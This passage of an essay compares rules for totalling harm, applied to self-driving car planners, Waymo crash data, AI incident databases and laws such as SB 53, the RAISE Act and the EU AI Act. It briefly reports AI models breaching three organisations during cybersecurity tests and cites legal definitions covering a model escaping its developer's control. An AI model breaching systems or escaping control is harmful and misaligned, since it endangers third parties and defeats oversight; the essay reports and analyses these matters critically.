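w(chance of this harm or a worse one, counting down the list) − w(chance of everything above it on the list)

When the 1 per cent risk is divided into ten kinds of crash, the first has a weight of w(0.001), the second has w(0.002) − w(0.001), and so on up to w(0.01) − w(0.009). When we add these weights, everything cancels except w(0.01), which is 0.117, the same as before the division. The same happens with any number of pieces, and the weights of all possible outcomes add up to 1. The method resembles a rank-weighted rule, but it ranks one person's possible outcomes instead of different people. Cumulative prospect theory, a later model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman,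 weights probabilities in a similar way.

Rank-dependent utility doesn't determine how many trips to consider together. If the weighting function w treats a probability of 1 in 2,000,000 as zero, the slower car still looks worse when we judge one trip at a time, however we divide the crashes. Over 100 million trips, the avoidable deaths are almost certain, so they can't be ignored. Anyone who weights probabilities must therefore choose whether to judge a single trip, a passenger's lifetime of trips or the whole fleet's trips. Under the sum rule with ordinary probabilities, the slower speed is better by the same ratio in all three cases.

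## How do the rules rank the options of a self-driving car?

A self-driving car constantly distributes small risks among the people around it, though it rarely has to choose whom to kill. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives as examples the car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle ahead. When software makes these choices, any imbalance in risk becomes an imbalance in actual crashes over millions of miles. Engineers therefore need a rule for aggregating harm even if no car ever faces a dilemma.

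### A planner built from several rules

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote several rules into the software that plans a car's path. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths, estimates the risk each would pose to every nearby road user, and follows the path with the lowest penalty score.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

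Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions. If a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by 2.4.

A curve fitted to American crash records converts this change into the probability of a serious injury, which serves as the harm score. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve because no vehicle protects them. The planner leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. The danger to a person varies along a path, so the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm at each point and uses the highest result.

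It then compares the risk of each path with a maximum acceptable risk. The car may exceed this maximum only if every path does. For instance, if overtaking some cyclists is too risky, the car must stay behind them. It ranks acceptable paths by a combination of risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no path is acceptable, it ranks them by risk alone.

The risk cost has four terms, each with an adjustable weight:

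- Average: the mean risk across all road users, which ranks paths as the sum rule does.
- Equality: the mean difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- Greatest harm: the largest harm that any possible collision would do, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- Responsibility: a deduction from the average term for the risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

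The first three favour different options in the seven-person example, if we treat the harms as certain and score them from 0 to 1. The average alone favours option A. Adding the equality term with the same weight gives 0.257 for A, 0.250 for B and 0.286 for C, so B is narrowly best. Adding the greatest harm as well makes C best with γ at 1 and B best with γ at 3.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimises only the risk to its own car, and with a standard planner that ignores risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner put its own car at about as much risk as the selfish one did, and pedestrians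 and cyclists at much less. The extra risk to the car was smaller than the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more risk than the car.

The simulated crashes were less encouraging, because people outside the car suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model. They tested only one set of weights, all equal, and left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which of the other three terms protected the cyclists.

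### What the terms get wrong

The equality term can make a path rank higher because the path endangers someone. Suppose the only road users are a cyclist and the car's passenger, and the greatest possible harm is the same on every path, so we can ignore the term for greatest harm.

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
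| 2 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 | **0.030** |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |

Path 2 might take the car closer to a crash barrier without leaving the cyclist more room. It triples the passenger's risk and helps nobody, but it has the lowest cost. Even path 3 has a lower cost than path 1, although it is worse for both people. The combination of average and equality therefore violates even the weak Pareto principle.

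This happens because the equality term has too much weight. With equal weights, the two terms add up to the average risk multiplied by more than 1 plus twice the Gini index, whereas the rule listed by Hall and colleagues adds the index at most once. In a large group, raising the risk to anyone in the safest quarter or so therefore lowers the sum. Giving equality at most half the weight of the average fixes this, because raising anyone's risk then never lowers the sum, however many road users there are.

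The greatest-harm term ignores probability. Suppose one path has a one in a million chance of a collision that would harm the cyclist by 0.9, and no other danger. Another has a one in ten chance of a collision that would harm the passenger by 0.5. The expected harm on the second path is more than 50,000 times as high. But with equal weights and γ at 1, the first path scores 0.90 and the second 0.575, and the planner takes the second because it picks the lowest score. Raising γ to 10 does not change the choice. A low enough limit on acceptable risk would exclude the second path, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit for society to set. Somebody also has to decide when a collision counts as possible, because the normal distributions the planner uses for its predictions never reach zero.

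Road users who are in no danger also affect the ranking. Suppose passing close to a cyclist gives the cyclist a risk of 0.02 and puts nobody else at risk. With two road users, the average and equality terms add up to 0.03. If the car also detects eight others who are in no danger, the terms add up to 0.006. The penalty for arriving late stays the same, so the car becomes more likely to pass close to a cyclist on a busy street. This happens because Geisslinger and colleagues divided the terms by the number of road users to keep the terms' range constant.

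Because of the limit on acceptable risk, a small difference in one person's risk can decide which path the planner chooses. If the limit is 0.02, the planner must reject a path that puts one person at a risk of 0.021 in favour of one that puts ten people at 0.019 each, although the second path has about nine times the total risk.

The responsibility rule breaks anonymity by design. Geisslinger and colleagues count people as responsible if they break traffic rules, if they could have prevented the collision, as a driver who hits someone from behind usually could, or if they bring a heavy vehicle onto the road. The rule is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of a car they know will stop. But the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running from an attacker.

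The formula for this term also seems to contain a mistake. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the deduction never to exceed the person's share of the average, but the printed formula doesn't divide the deduction by the number of road users. With two road users, a jaywalker who is 60 per cent responsible adds 50 per cent of their risk to the average term, but the deduction is 60 per cent of their risk. The car can then lower its cost by increasing the jaywalker's risk. Dividing the deduction by the number of road users would fix this.

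### Learning the same rule by trial and error

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the first three terms in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Their program is rewarded for making progress, penalized for collisions, and required to keep its accumulated risk below a limit. That risk covers everyone in the ethical mode but only the car in the selfish mode. They trained the program on 1,300 scenarios recorded in real traffic and tested it on 75 others.

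| Mode | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

The ethical mode was better for other people at every limit, and at the two stricter limits it was also better for the car. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving also protects the car. This is possible, but it would be odd for a program to protect the car less well because that was its only aim. The selfish mode may instead have done worse because the program only has to keep the risk cost below the limit, not reduce it as far as it can. A limit of 0.6 is probably easier to meet when the cost covers the car alone than when it adds up three terms for everyone. A version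 that treated the risk cost as an ordinary penalty, without a limit, showed the small trade-off one would expect. Switching from the selfish to the ethical mode raised the car's risk from 0.040 to 0.045 and lowered the risk to others from 0.164 to 0.158.

The results also varied a lot between scenarios. In the ethical mode with a limit of 0.6, the standard deviation of the risk to others was about as large as the average. The program also estimated risks to pedestrians and cyclists using their actual recorded movements with some random noise added, which no car on a real road could do.

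### Rules for unavoidable collisions

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, propose separate rules for emergencies in which every available action leads to a collision. The title reflects their view that machines can't deliberate about morality, so the people who design them have to choose the rule. To measure a person's expected harm, they multiply the change in speed by a constant for how vulnerable that kind of road user is, and average the result over the possible outcomes. They offer three ways to combine these harms.

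The first rule minimises the sum of the harms. Designers can weight each person's harm by what Evans and colleagues call a valence, which reflects how strong a claim to safety society thinks that person has. A child, for example, might get a higher valence than an adult. Weighting harms this way gives up anonymity, as the responsibility term does, but for a different reason.

The second rule, based on Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. The car must still obey traffic law and may not endanger people who had no part in the emergency, for instance by driving onto the pavement. The threshold limits the absolute priority that leximin gives to the worst harmed. With a threshold of 30 in the seven-person example, the rule would reduce person 1's harm from 60 to 59 even if this harmed the other six by 29 each, but not if it harmed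 them by 31 each.

The third rule, which is meant to be egalitarian, multiplies each person's expected harm by a variance and adds up the results. Evans and colleagues don't fully clarify whether the variance is across road users or across actions, but the formula fails either way. If it is across road users, any equal distribution scores 0 however severe the harm, as with the Gini index. If it is across actions, an action that is middling for everyone can score 0 and rank above one that is better for everyone.

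### From one car to a fleet

A rule that looks sensible for one manoeuvre can shift harm from one group to another when thousands of cars follow it. Goodall describes a patent in which a self-driving car travels between a large truck and a small car. To minimise overall harm, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers will have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without having agreed to it. If poorer people tend to own the smaller cars, they will bear more of the risk. Human drivers have such habits too, but theirs differ and partly cancel out.

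In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed that authorities license automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human driving, a standard it called a positive balance of risks. This is a sum rule applied to whole fleets. For example, human drivers in a city might injure 70 vehicle occupants, 20 pedestrians and 10 cyclists a year, while driverless cars would injure 30, 22 and 14. The total would fall from 100 to 66, so the fleet would meet the standard, although 40 per cent more cyclists would be hurt.

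An alternative rule requires that no group be worse off than it is with human drivers. It would reject the fleet in the example, but also a fleet that prevented all 70 injuries to vehicle occupants and injured one more cyclist. Like the group penalty proposed by Beckers and colleagues, the rule depends on which groups somebody has listed.

#### What the crash figures show

The most detailed figures come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo publishes percentage reductions and the number of injury crashes avoided, which together give the approximate totals.

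| Crashes with injuries to | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 94 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 44 | 8 | 82% |
| Anyone | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |

The two rules agree given these figures, because the total falls by 82 per cent and all three vulnerable groups gain at least as much as road users overall. The figures do not support the fear that driverless cars would protect their passengers at the expense of cyclists and pedestrians.

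The table counts crashes without weighting them by harm, so a crash that causes a bruise counts as much as one that breaks a spine. Weighting by severity would probably strengthen the result, because crashes with serious injuries or deaths fell by 95 per cent. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. That matters if harm is measured in DALYs, because deaths can dominate the total.

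The human figures are estimates too. Clubic reports that Waymo applies a 32 per cent correction to injury crashes because human drivers don't report all of theirs. Without it, the overall reduction would still be about three quarters. Other critics, cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), object that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet that includes old ones mainly shows the value of automatic braking. An insurance study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses much of this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance.

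The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Drivers behind a Waymo therefore benefit too, though less than drivers in front of one.

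If we group people by city instead of by type of road user, the two rules disagree. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), crashes were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin (4 per cent, according to Clubic). The fleet easily passes the sum rule, but by these figures the people of Austin are worse off. The increase may well be due to chance, because the Austin sample was small and the rates imply only about 64 Waymo crashes in all four cities over 50 million miles.

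A regulator who uses the no-group-worse-off rule therefore has to decide how much evidence is needed to show that a group is worse off. If any increase counts, random variation will eventually block almost every fleet. But a rule that requires a statistically clear increase will rarely protect small groups, because they have too few crashes to show one. Even in Waymo's much larger data set, the reduction for motorcyclists fell from 84 to 82 per cent between an earlier edition and the latest one, which corresponds to about two extra crashes.

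#### Empty cars

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all American operators for 2021 to 2024 and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rises to 44 per cent when only cars with passengers are counted, so the lack of occupants to injure in empty cars explains about 42 per cent of the gap.

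Under the sum rule, an injury avoided because the seat is empty counts the same as one avoided by braking. But finding out whether passengers as a group are worse off requires comparing occupied cars with occupied cars. Empty trips also add miles. If a taxi drove five empty miles for every ten with a passenger, a crash rate 68 per cent lower per mile would be only 52 per cent lower per mile of passenger travel.

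Even under the broader of two definitions of driverless operation, 79 per cent of the crashes in Jang's data involved Waymo cars. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what another operator's software would do.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so their failures are correlated, whereas one human driver falling asleep doesn't make the others do so. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's crashes, gives a mild example. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around freeway construction sites. Federal records showed no related crashes in Phoenix, but the problem affected service in several cities at once.

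Suppose a fleet of 4,000 cars has one serious crash a month on average. If each car has an independent 1 in 4,000 chance of such a crash every month, the chance of ten or more crashes in a month is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that all the crashes come from a shared fault, which has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any month and gives each car a 1 in 40 chance of crashing when it does. The average is still one crash a month, but the fleet has none in most months and about 100 when the fault appears. The sum rule ranks the two fleets equally, so only a concern to avoid catastrophes favours the first.

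Correlation also weakens the evidence that regulators use to apply either rule. The first fleet would average 12 crashes in its first year, so regulators could soon estimate its true crash rate from its record. The second would have an 89 per cent chance of having no crashes that year, and a 55 per cent chance of having none in five years. Hundreds of millions of miles therefore provide less evidence about the risk from rare shared faults than they would about the risk from independent drivers, and every software update can introduce new faults. But a company that discovers a fault can correct it in all its cars or take them off the road, which nobody can do with the bad habits of human drivers.

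A shared fault can also put one group at particular risk. A driver who tends to overlook cyclists at dusk endangers only those on the streets that driver uses, but software with the same weakness would endanger cyclists in every city where it operates. A regulator who looked only at total injuries might not notice the danger to cyclists.

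## How do databases and laws total the harm done by AI systems?

For most AI systems, nobody has figures as good as Waymo's crash counts. The main records are public databases of incidents, such as wrongful arrests, fake videos and dangerous advice from chatbots. Annotators seldom know how much each victim lost, so they often record severity only as a rank, such as minor, moderate or severe. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that editors of one large database often rate the severity of the same incident differently.

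### Ranking the victims

AI Harmonics is a method for deciding which kinds of harm from AI are most urgent when severity is known only as a rank. Vei and colleagues tried it on the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents involving AI and automation. They used 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024, each naming a kind of harm and a group that suffered it. The method has four steps:

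1. Put the groups in order of severity. The main analysis gives rank 1 to artists and other content creators, followed by the subjects of a system, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups and government, with the general public at rank 9.
2. For each kind of harm, work out what share of the annotations concerns each group.
3. Draw a curve with the running total of these shares on the horizontal axis and the rank divided by 9 on the vertical axis.
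4. Measure the area under the curve, which is the score.

Suppose a kind of harm has ten annotations, six about users and four about vulnerable groups. The curve rises from 5/9 to 6/9 over the first 60 per cent of its width and from 6/9 to 7/9 over the rest, so the area is 0.6 × 0.611 + 0.4 × 0.722 = 0.656. There is a shorter way to get the same number:

score = (average rank − ½) / number of ranks

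The average rank here is 6.4, and 5.9 divided by 9 is again 0.656.

Political and economic harms had the highest score, 0.85. Physical and psychological harms both scored 0.73, harms to autonomy 0.53, and financial and business harms 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms are the most urgent.

But the ranks are assigned by type of victim, regardless of what happened to them. A death has rank 1 if the victim is an artist, and a minor nuisance has rank 9 if it affects the general public. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and invite others to replace it, but their conclusion depends on the order. Reversing it turns every score into 1 minus that score, which puts financial harms first at 0.49 and political ones last at 0.15. When they allowed every possible order, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. They also found that swapping neighbouring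 groups up to five times hardly changed the results, which is reassuring only if the original order is roughly right.

The method also needs more than an order, although Vei and colleagues say it doesn't. Averaging ranks treats every step between them as equal, which ordinal data do not justify. Suppose half the annotations for harm P concern artists and half concern workers, while all those for harm Q concern businesses. Both have an average rank of 3. Dropping a group that neither harm affects can break this tie either way. If we drop investors from the list, workers move down to rank 4 and Q scores higher. If we drop the subjects of a system instead, businesses move down to rank 2 and workers to rank 4, and P scores higher.

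Vei and colleagues check their scores against the criticality index, a measure from cyber risk research, and find close agreement. This agreement was guaranteed, because they also prove that the two measures are the same quantity on slightly different scales.

#### Does the score measure a total?

Like an ordinary Gini index, the AI Harmonics score doesn't change when every harm doubles, so it can't measure total harm. The score depends on each group's share of the annotations and on how the harms rank by severity, and these stay the same if every group has twice as many annotations or every harm is twice as bad.

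More harm can lower the score. If we add 20 annotations about artists to the ten in the example, the average rank drops from 6.4 to 2.8 and the score from 0.656 to 0.256. Those 20 extra incidents would lead a regulator who relied on the score to think that this kind of harm had become less urgent. In the AIAAIC data, violations of human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts, with 40 annotations about vulnerable groups and 39 about users. Physical harm had 22 and 14 but scored higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.67.

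The score Vei and colleagues use is an average rank. They describe it as a measure of concentration, but a kind of harm that affects only artists scores 0.06 and one that affects only the general public scores 0.94, although both are as concentrated as possible.

### The shape of the severity ratings

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses data that rank the harms themselves. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. Each kind gets separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the annotator infers from the description. The June 2026 version covers 1,498 incidents.

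For each kind of harm, Giudici and colleagues make a table of counts with five rows, for severity levels 1 to 5, and three columns, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then build a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve behind the Gini index to several columns at once. Each set of rows gives a point with four coordinates, which are the set's share of the five rows and its share of the incidents in each column. Levels 2 and 5, for example, make up two fifths of the rows. There are 32 such sets, including the empty one, and the zonoid is the smallest convex solid that contains all their points. If the rows are identical, the points lie on a line, and the solid gets fatter as the rows differ more.

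Two indices then summarise how much the rows differ. The relative distance-Gini is calculated by dividing each count by its column's average, averaging the distances between every pair of rows, and dividing the result by twice the number of columns. The other is based on volumes.

Suppose every incident has the same rating. After the division, one row contains 5, 5 and 5, and the other four contain zeros. The distance between the full row and an empty one is √75, or about 8.66, and this applies to 8 of the 25 ordered pairs of rows, counting each row's pair with itself. The average distance over all 25 pairs is 2.77, and dividing by 6 gives a distance-Gini of 0.462. The result is the same whether every incident is at the mildest level or the gravest.

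Giudici and colleagues found the highest value, 0.461, for environmental harm. They also used the AI Harmonics formula to calculate average-rank scores for the same data. These scores show which level the incidents are at.

| Kind of harm | Average-rank score, direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | **0.461** |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
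| Malicious content | **0.359** | 0.359 |

With six possible ratings, a kind of harm would have an average-rank score of exactly 0.25 if every incident were rated 1 for it. Almost every incident is rated 1, the lowest positive rating, for environmental harm, so environmental harm comes first on the distance-Gini. A 1 probably means little or no harm, since a sample row in the paper gives a 1 for malicious content to an incident that injured people on an aeroplane. The volume index ranks all ten kinds of harm in exactly the opposite order to their average-rank scores for direct harm.

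This happens because neither index uses the order of the severity levels. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. If we swapped the counts for levels 1 and 5 in all three columns, more than a thousand incidents would move to the highest severity level, but both indices would stay the same.

| Measure | If every count doubles | If all incidents go from mildest to gravest |
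|---|---|---|
| AI Harmonics score | No change | Rises |
| Relative distance-Gini | No change | No change |
| Volume index | No change | No change |
| Unscaled distance-Gini | Doubles | No change |

Total harm would rise in both cases, so none of these measures can be used as a substitute for it. The unscaled distance-Gini, which Giudici and colleagues report for reference, does respond to the number of incidents, but not to how severe they are.

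Giudici and colleagues warn that high index values don't by themselves mean graver harm, more incidents or more victims. They still suggest that the indices can help identify kinds of harm that deserve attention. That suggestion is hard to accept because the index is highest where the annotators found the least harm.

The data would support a more modest comparison. If one kind of harm has at least as many incidents as another at level 5, at level 4 or above, and so on down the scale, then it is at least as bad on any numerical scale that assigns more harm to higher levels. If it has more mild incidents but fewer severe ones, the levels alone don't determine which is worse. Even this comparison treats all incidents at the same level as equally bad, whether they harmed one person or a million. The tracker has fields for the number of people affected, but neither method uses them.

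### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws have a simpler task than databases, because they only have to separate the incidents that count from those that don't. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

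The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds but does not count falls in share value as damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

If ten separate incidents each kill 49 people and an eleventh kills 51, only the eleventh is above the threshold, although the other ten killed 490 people in total. The two thresholds don't combine either, so an incident with 49 deaths and $900 million of damage would still meet neither. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so 51 serious injuries are enough but 50 deaths are not.

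The result also depends on what counts as a single incident. If the same fault in the same model caused all ten, a lawyer could argue that they were one incident with 490 deaths.

There is a reasonable case for a threshold. These laws are mainly meant to make developers plan for disasters, and New York's law states that its duties add to those under other laws, so courts can still deal with smaller incidents. But that purpose doesn't explain why the number should be 50. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53 that a California Assembly committee analysed, and more than 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis.

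Both laws use a different rule for reporting. Developers must report any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, however many people it hurts, and any theft of or tampering with a model that leads to an injury. They would therefore have to report the ten incidents with 49 deaths if the model had escaped their control. They would probably not have to if terrorists had deliberately used it to make a weapon, because the remaining clause on actual harm covers only catastrophic risks that have materialised.

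SB 53 requires the California Office of Emergency Services to report "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The first report, under Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, is due on January 1, 2027. The law doesn't specify how to aggregate the information. If the office publishes only the number of incidents, an incident with one injury will count the same as one with 500 deaths.

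Congress may also have to compare the thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws has so far been a statute. Under a proposed revision of the leading bill, state laws that are more protective than the federal one would survive. But a federal law that covered disasters with at least 20 deaths, regardless of property damage, would be more protective than SB 53 in some disasters and less in others, so someone would need a rule for weighing those cases against each other.

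#### One death is enough in Europe

The EU's AI Act has no minimum number of victims. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
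- serious harm to property or the environment

For health, this works like a rule based only on the harm to the worst-harmed person. It covers each of the ten incidents that the California threshold leaves out. But if a faulty hospital program gave 10,000 patients a mild headache, the harm to health would not count as serious, and adding more patients would not change that.

The two approaches can cover entirely different options in the seven-person example. A law like California's that applied when more than three people each suffered a harm of at least 25 would cover only option C, which harms four people by 25 each. A law like the EU's that applied when anyone suffered a harm of at least 50 would cover only option A, which harms one person by 60. Neither law would cover option B, with harms of 35 and 30, although its total harm is higher than A's.

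### Frequency-number lines

Regulators of chemical plants and other industrial hazards also pay special attention to large accidents, but they take frequency into account. For every number N, they plot how often they expect accidents with at least N deaths, then check whether the curve stays below a limit known as a frequency-number line. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites lowers the permitted frequency a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Accidents with ten or more deaths should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more at most once in ten million years.

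Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a single point in 2001, treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability was above 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths but gives no probability, and requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. Frequency-number lines also account for repeated accidents. A site that had ten accidents in a year, with 49 deaths in each, would be far above the Dutch line.

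In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argue that these lines lead to inconsistent decisions. To see how this can happen under the Dutch limits, suppose a company has two designs for a plant, each with only one possible accident.

| Choice | Frequency of 10 or more deaths | Frequency of 100 or more deaths | Within the limits? |
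|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years | |
| Design X | 1.5 in 100,000 years | 0 | No |
| Design Y | 0.015 in 100,000 years | 1.5 in 10 million years | No |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 0.76 in 100,000 years | 0.75 in 10 million years | Yes |

The regulator would have to reject both designs but could approve a coin toss between them, even though the company would still build one of the two. Judging by expected harm could never lead to that result, however much extra weight large accidents were given. Evans and Verlander recommend using expected harm instead, with extra weight for large accidents if society wants it. A regulator would then have to state how much worse 100 deaths in one accident are than 100 deaths in separate accidents, which a frequency-number line leaves unclear.

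### Three breached organisations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These figures count organisations and computers, not harm to people. To apply the sum rule, we would need to know how much time staff spent on repairs, whose information the models could see, and how much harm the people involved suffered. To apply minimax, we would need to know who was harmed most. Even the number of incidents is debatable, since one could count a single failure in how Anthropic ran its tests or three separate breaches.

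The other rules can be applied, but the results aren't very informative. The AI Harmonics score would be 0.28 whether the victims were three businesses or 3,000. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but three breaches are very unlikely to have met its threshold of more than 50 people injured or $1 billion of damage. Its reporting rule for loss of control would apply only if somebody was physically hurt. The breaches might count under the EU definition if they exposed personal data in violation of European law or did serious harm to property, but a count of victims doesn't show whether they did.

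A threshold based on injuries and large losses therefore tends to miss incidents that could give early warning of worse ones. These breaches may have done little harm, but they are evidence of what similar models could do elsewhere. Under any aggregation rule, that is a reason to require reports of such incidents regardless of the total harm.

### Can an institution be harmed?

All the rules so far assume that harm happens to individuals. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) argues that AI can also harm society itself, and that this harm is not just the sum of what individuals suffer. Suppose a program manipulates voters. Each voter may lose very little, and some will be pleased with the result, but everybody has an interest in fair elections, including people who never encountered the program. Few people could prove a loss in court. Smuha therefore looks to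 environmental law, under which authorities can act against pollution without waiting for an individual victim to complain.

The usual reply is that an election or a court can't suffer, so damage to it matters only because it harms individuals. Suppose the manipulation raises the chance of a bad policy by one percentage point, and the policy would harm each of ten million people by 1 on a scale where a death is 100. The expected harm is 100,000, equal to 1,000 deaths. The sum rule can therefore treat damage to institutions as very serious without a separate entry for the institution, which could count the same harm twice.

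This reply works better under the sum rule than under the others. Each person's expected harm is 0.01. Minimax gives this no weight if anyone else faces a larger harm, and limited aggregation excludes it when the alternative is a grave harm. The sum rule is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can measure a one-percentage-point change in the chance of a bad policy. Even someone who accepts the reply might therefore prefer to monitor elections and courts directly. The EU definition partly supports this by including breaches of fundamental rights obligations alongside deaths and injuries.

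A harder case for the reply is a court that relies on a faulty program to decide who is guilty but, by luck, gets every verdict right. No defendant is worse off than they would have been in a fair trial, yet the court has become worse at its job. Explaining what is wrong only in terms of harm to individuals requires counting each defendant's risk of wrongful conviction as a harm, even though no one was wrongly convicted.

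## Can the rule be found by asking people?

Every rule so far breaks an axiom that somebody finds compelling, and philosophers and economists have mostly chosen between the axioms by consulting their own intuitions. Asking a wider public could show which axioms other people accept, or it could settle the matter by a vote, whether or not the voters are right.

### Taking a pound from the poor

Cowell and colleagues gave respondents in Britain and Norway a questionnaire to test the dilemma that Fleurbaey and Tungodden had proved. It described people who earn £50,000 a year and people who earn £10,000. In one scenario, each richer person loses £1 so that a poorer person can gain, and respondents said how large the gain would have to be. In the other, a poorer person loses £1 so that richer people can gain £100 each, and respondents said how many would have to gain.

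Someone who refuses the first trade, whatever the gain, lets tiny losses to well-off people outweigh a large benefit to a poor one. Someone who refuses the second, however many people gain, gives the poor absolute priority, as leximin does. Most respondents rejected both extremes, but they disagreed widely about how much was enough. In the first scenario, 37 per cent of answers were below a tenth of the median and 15 per cent were more than ten times it. In the second, 23 per cent of answers were that £100 for a single rich person would justify taking £1 from a poor one.

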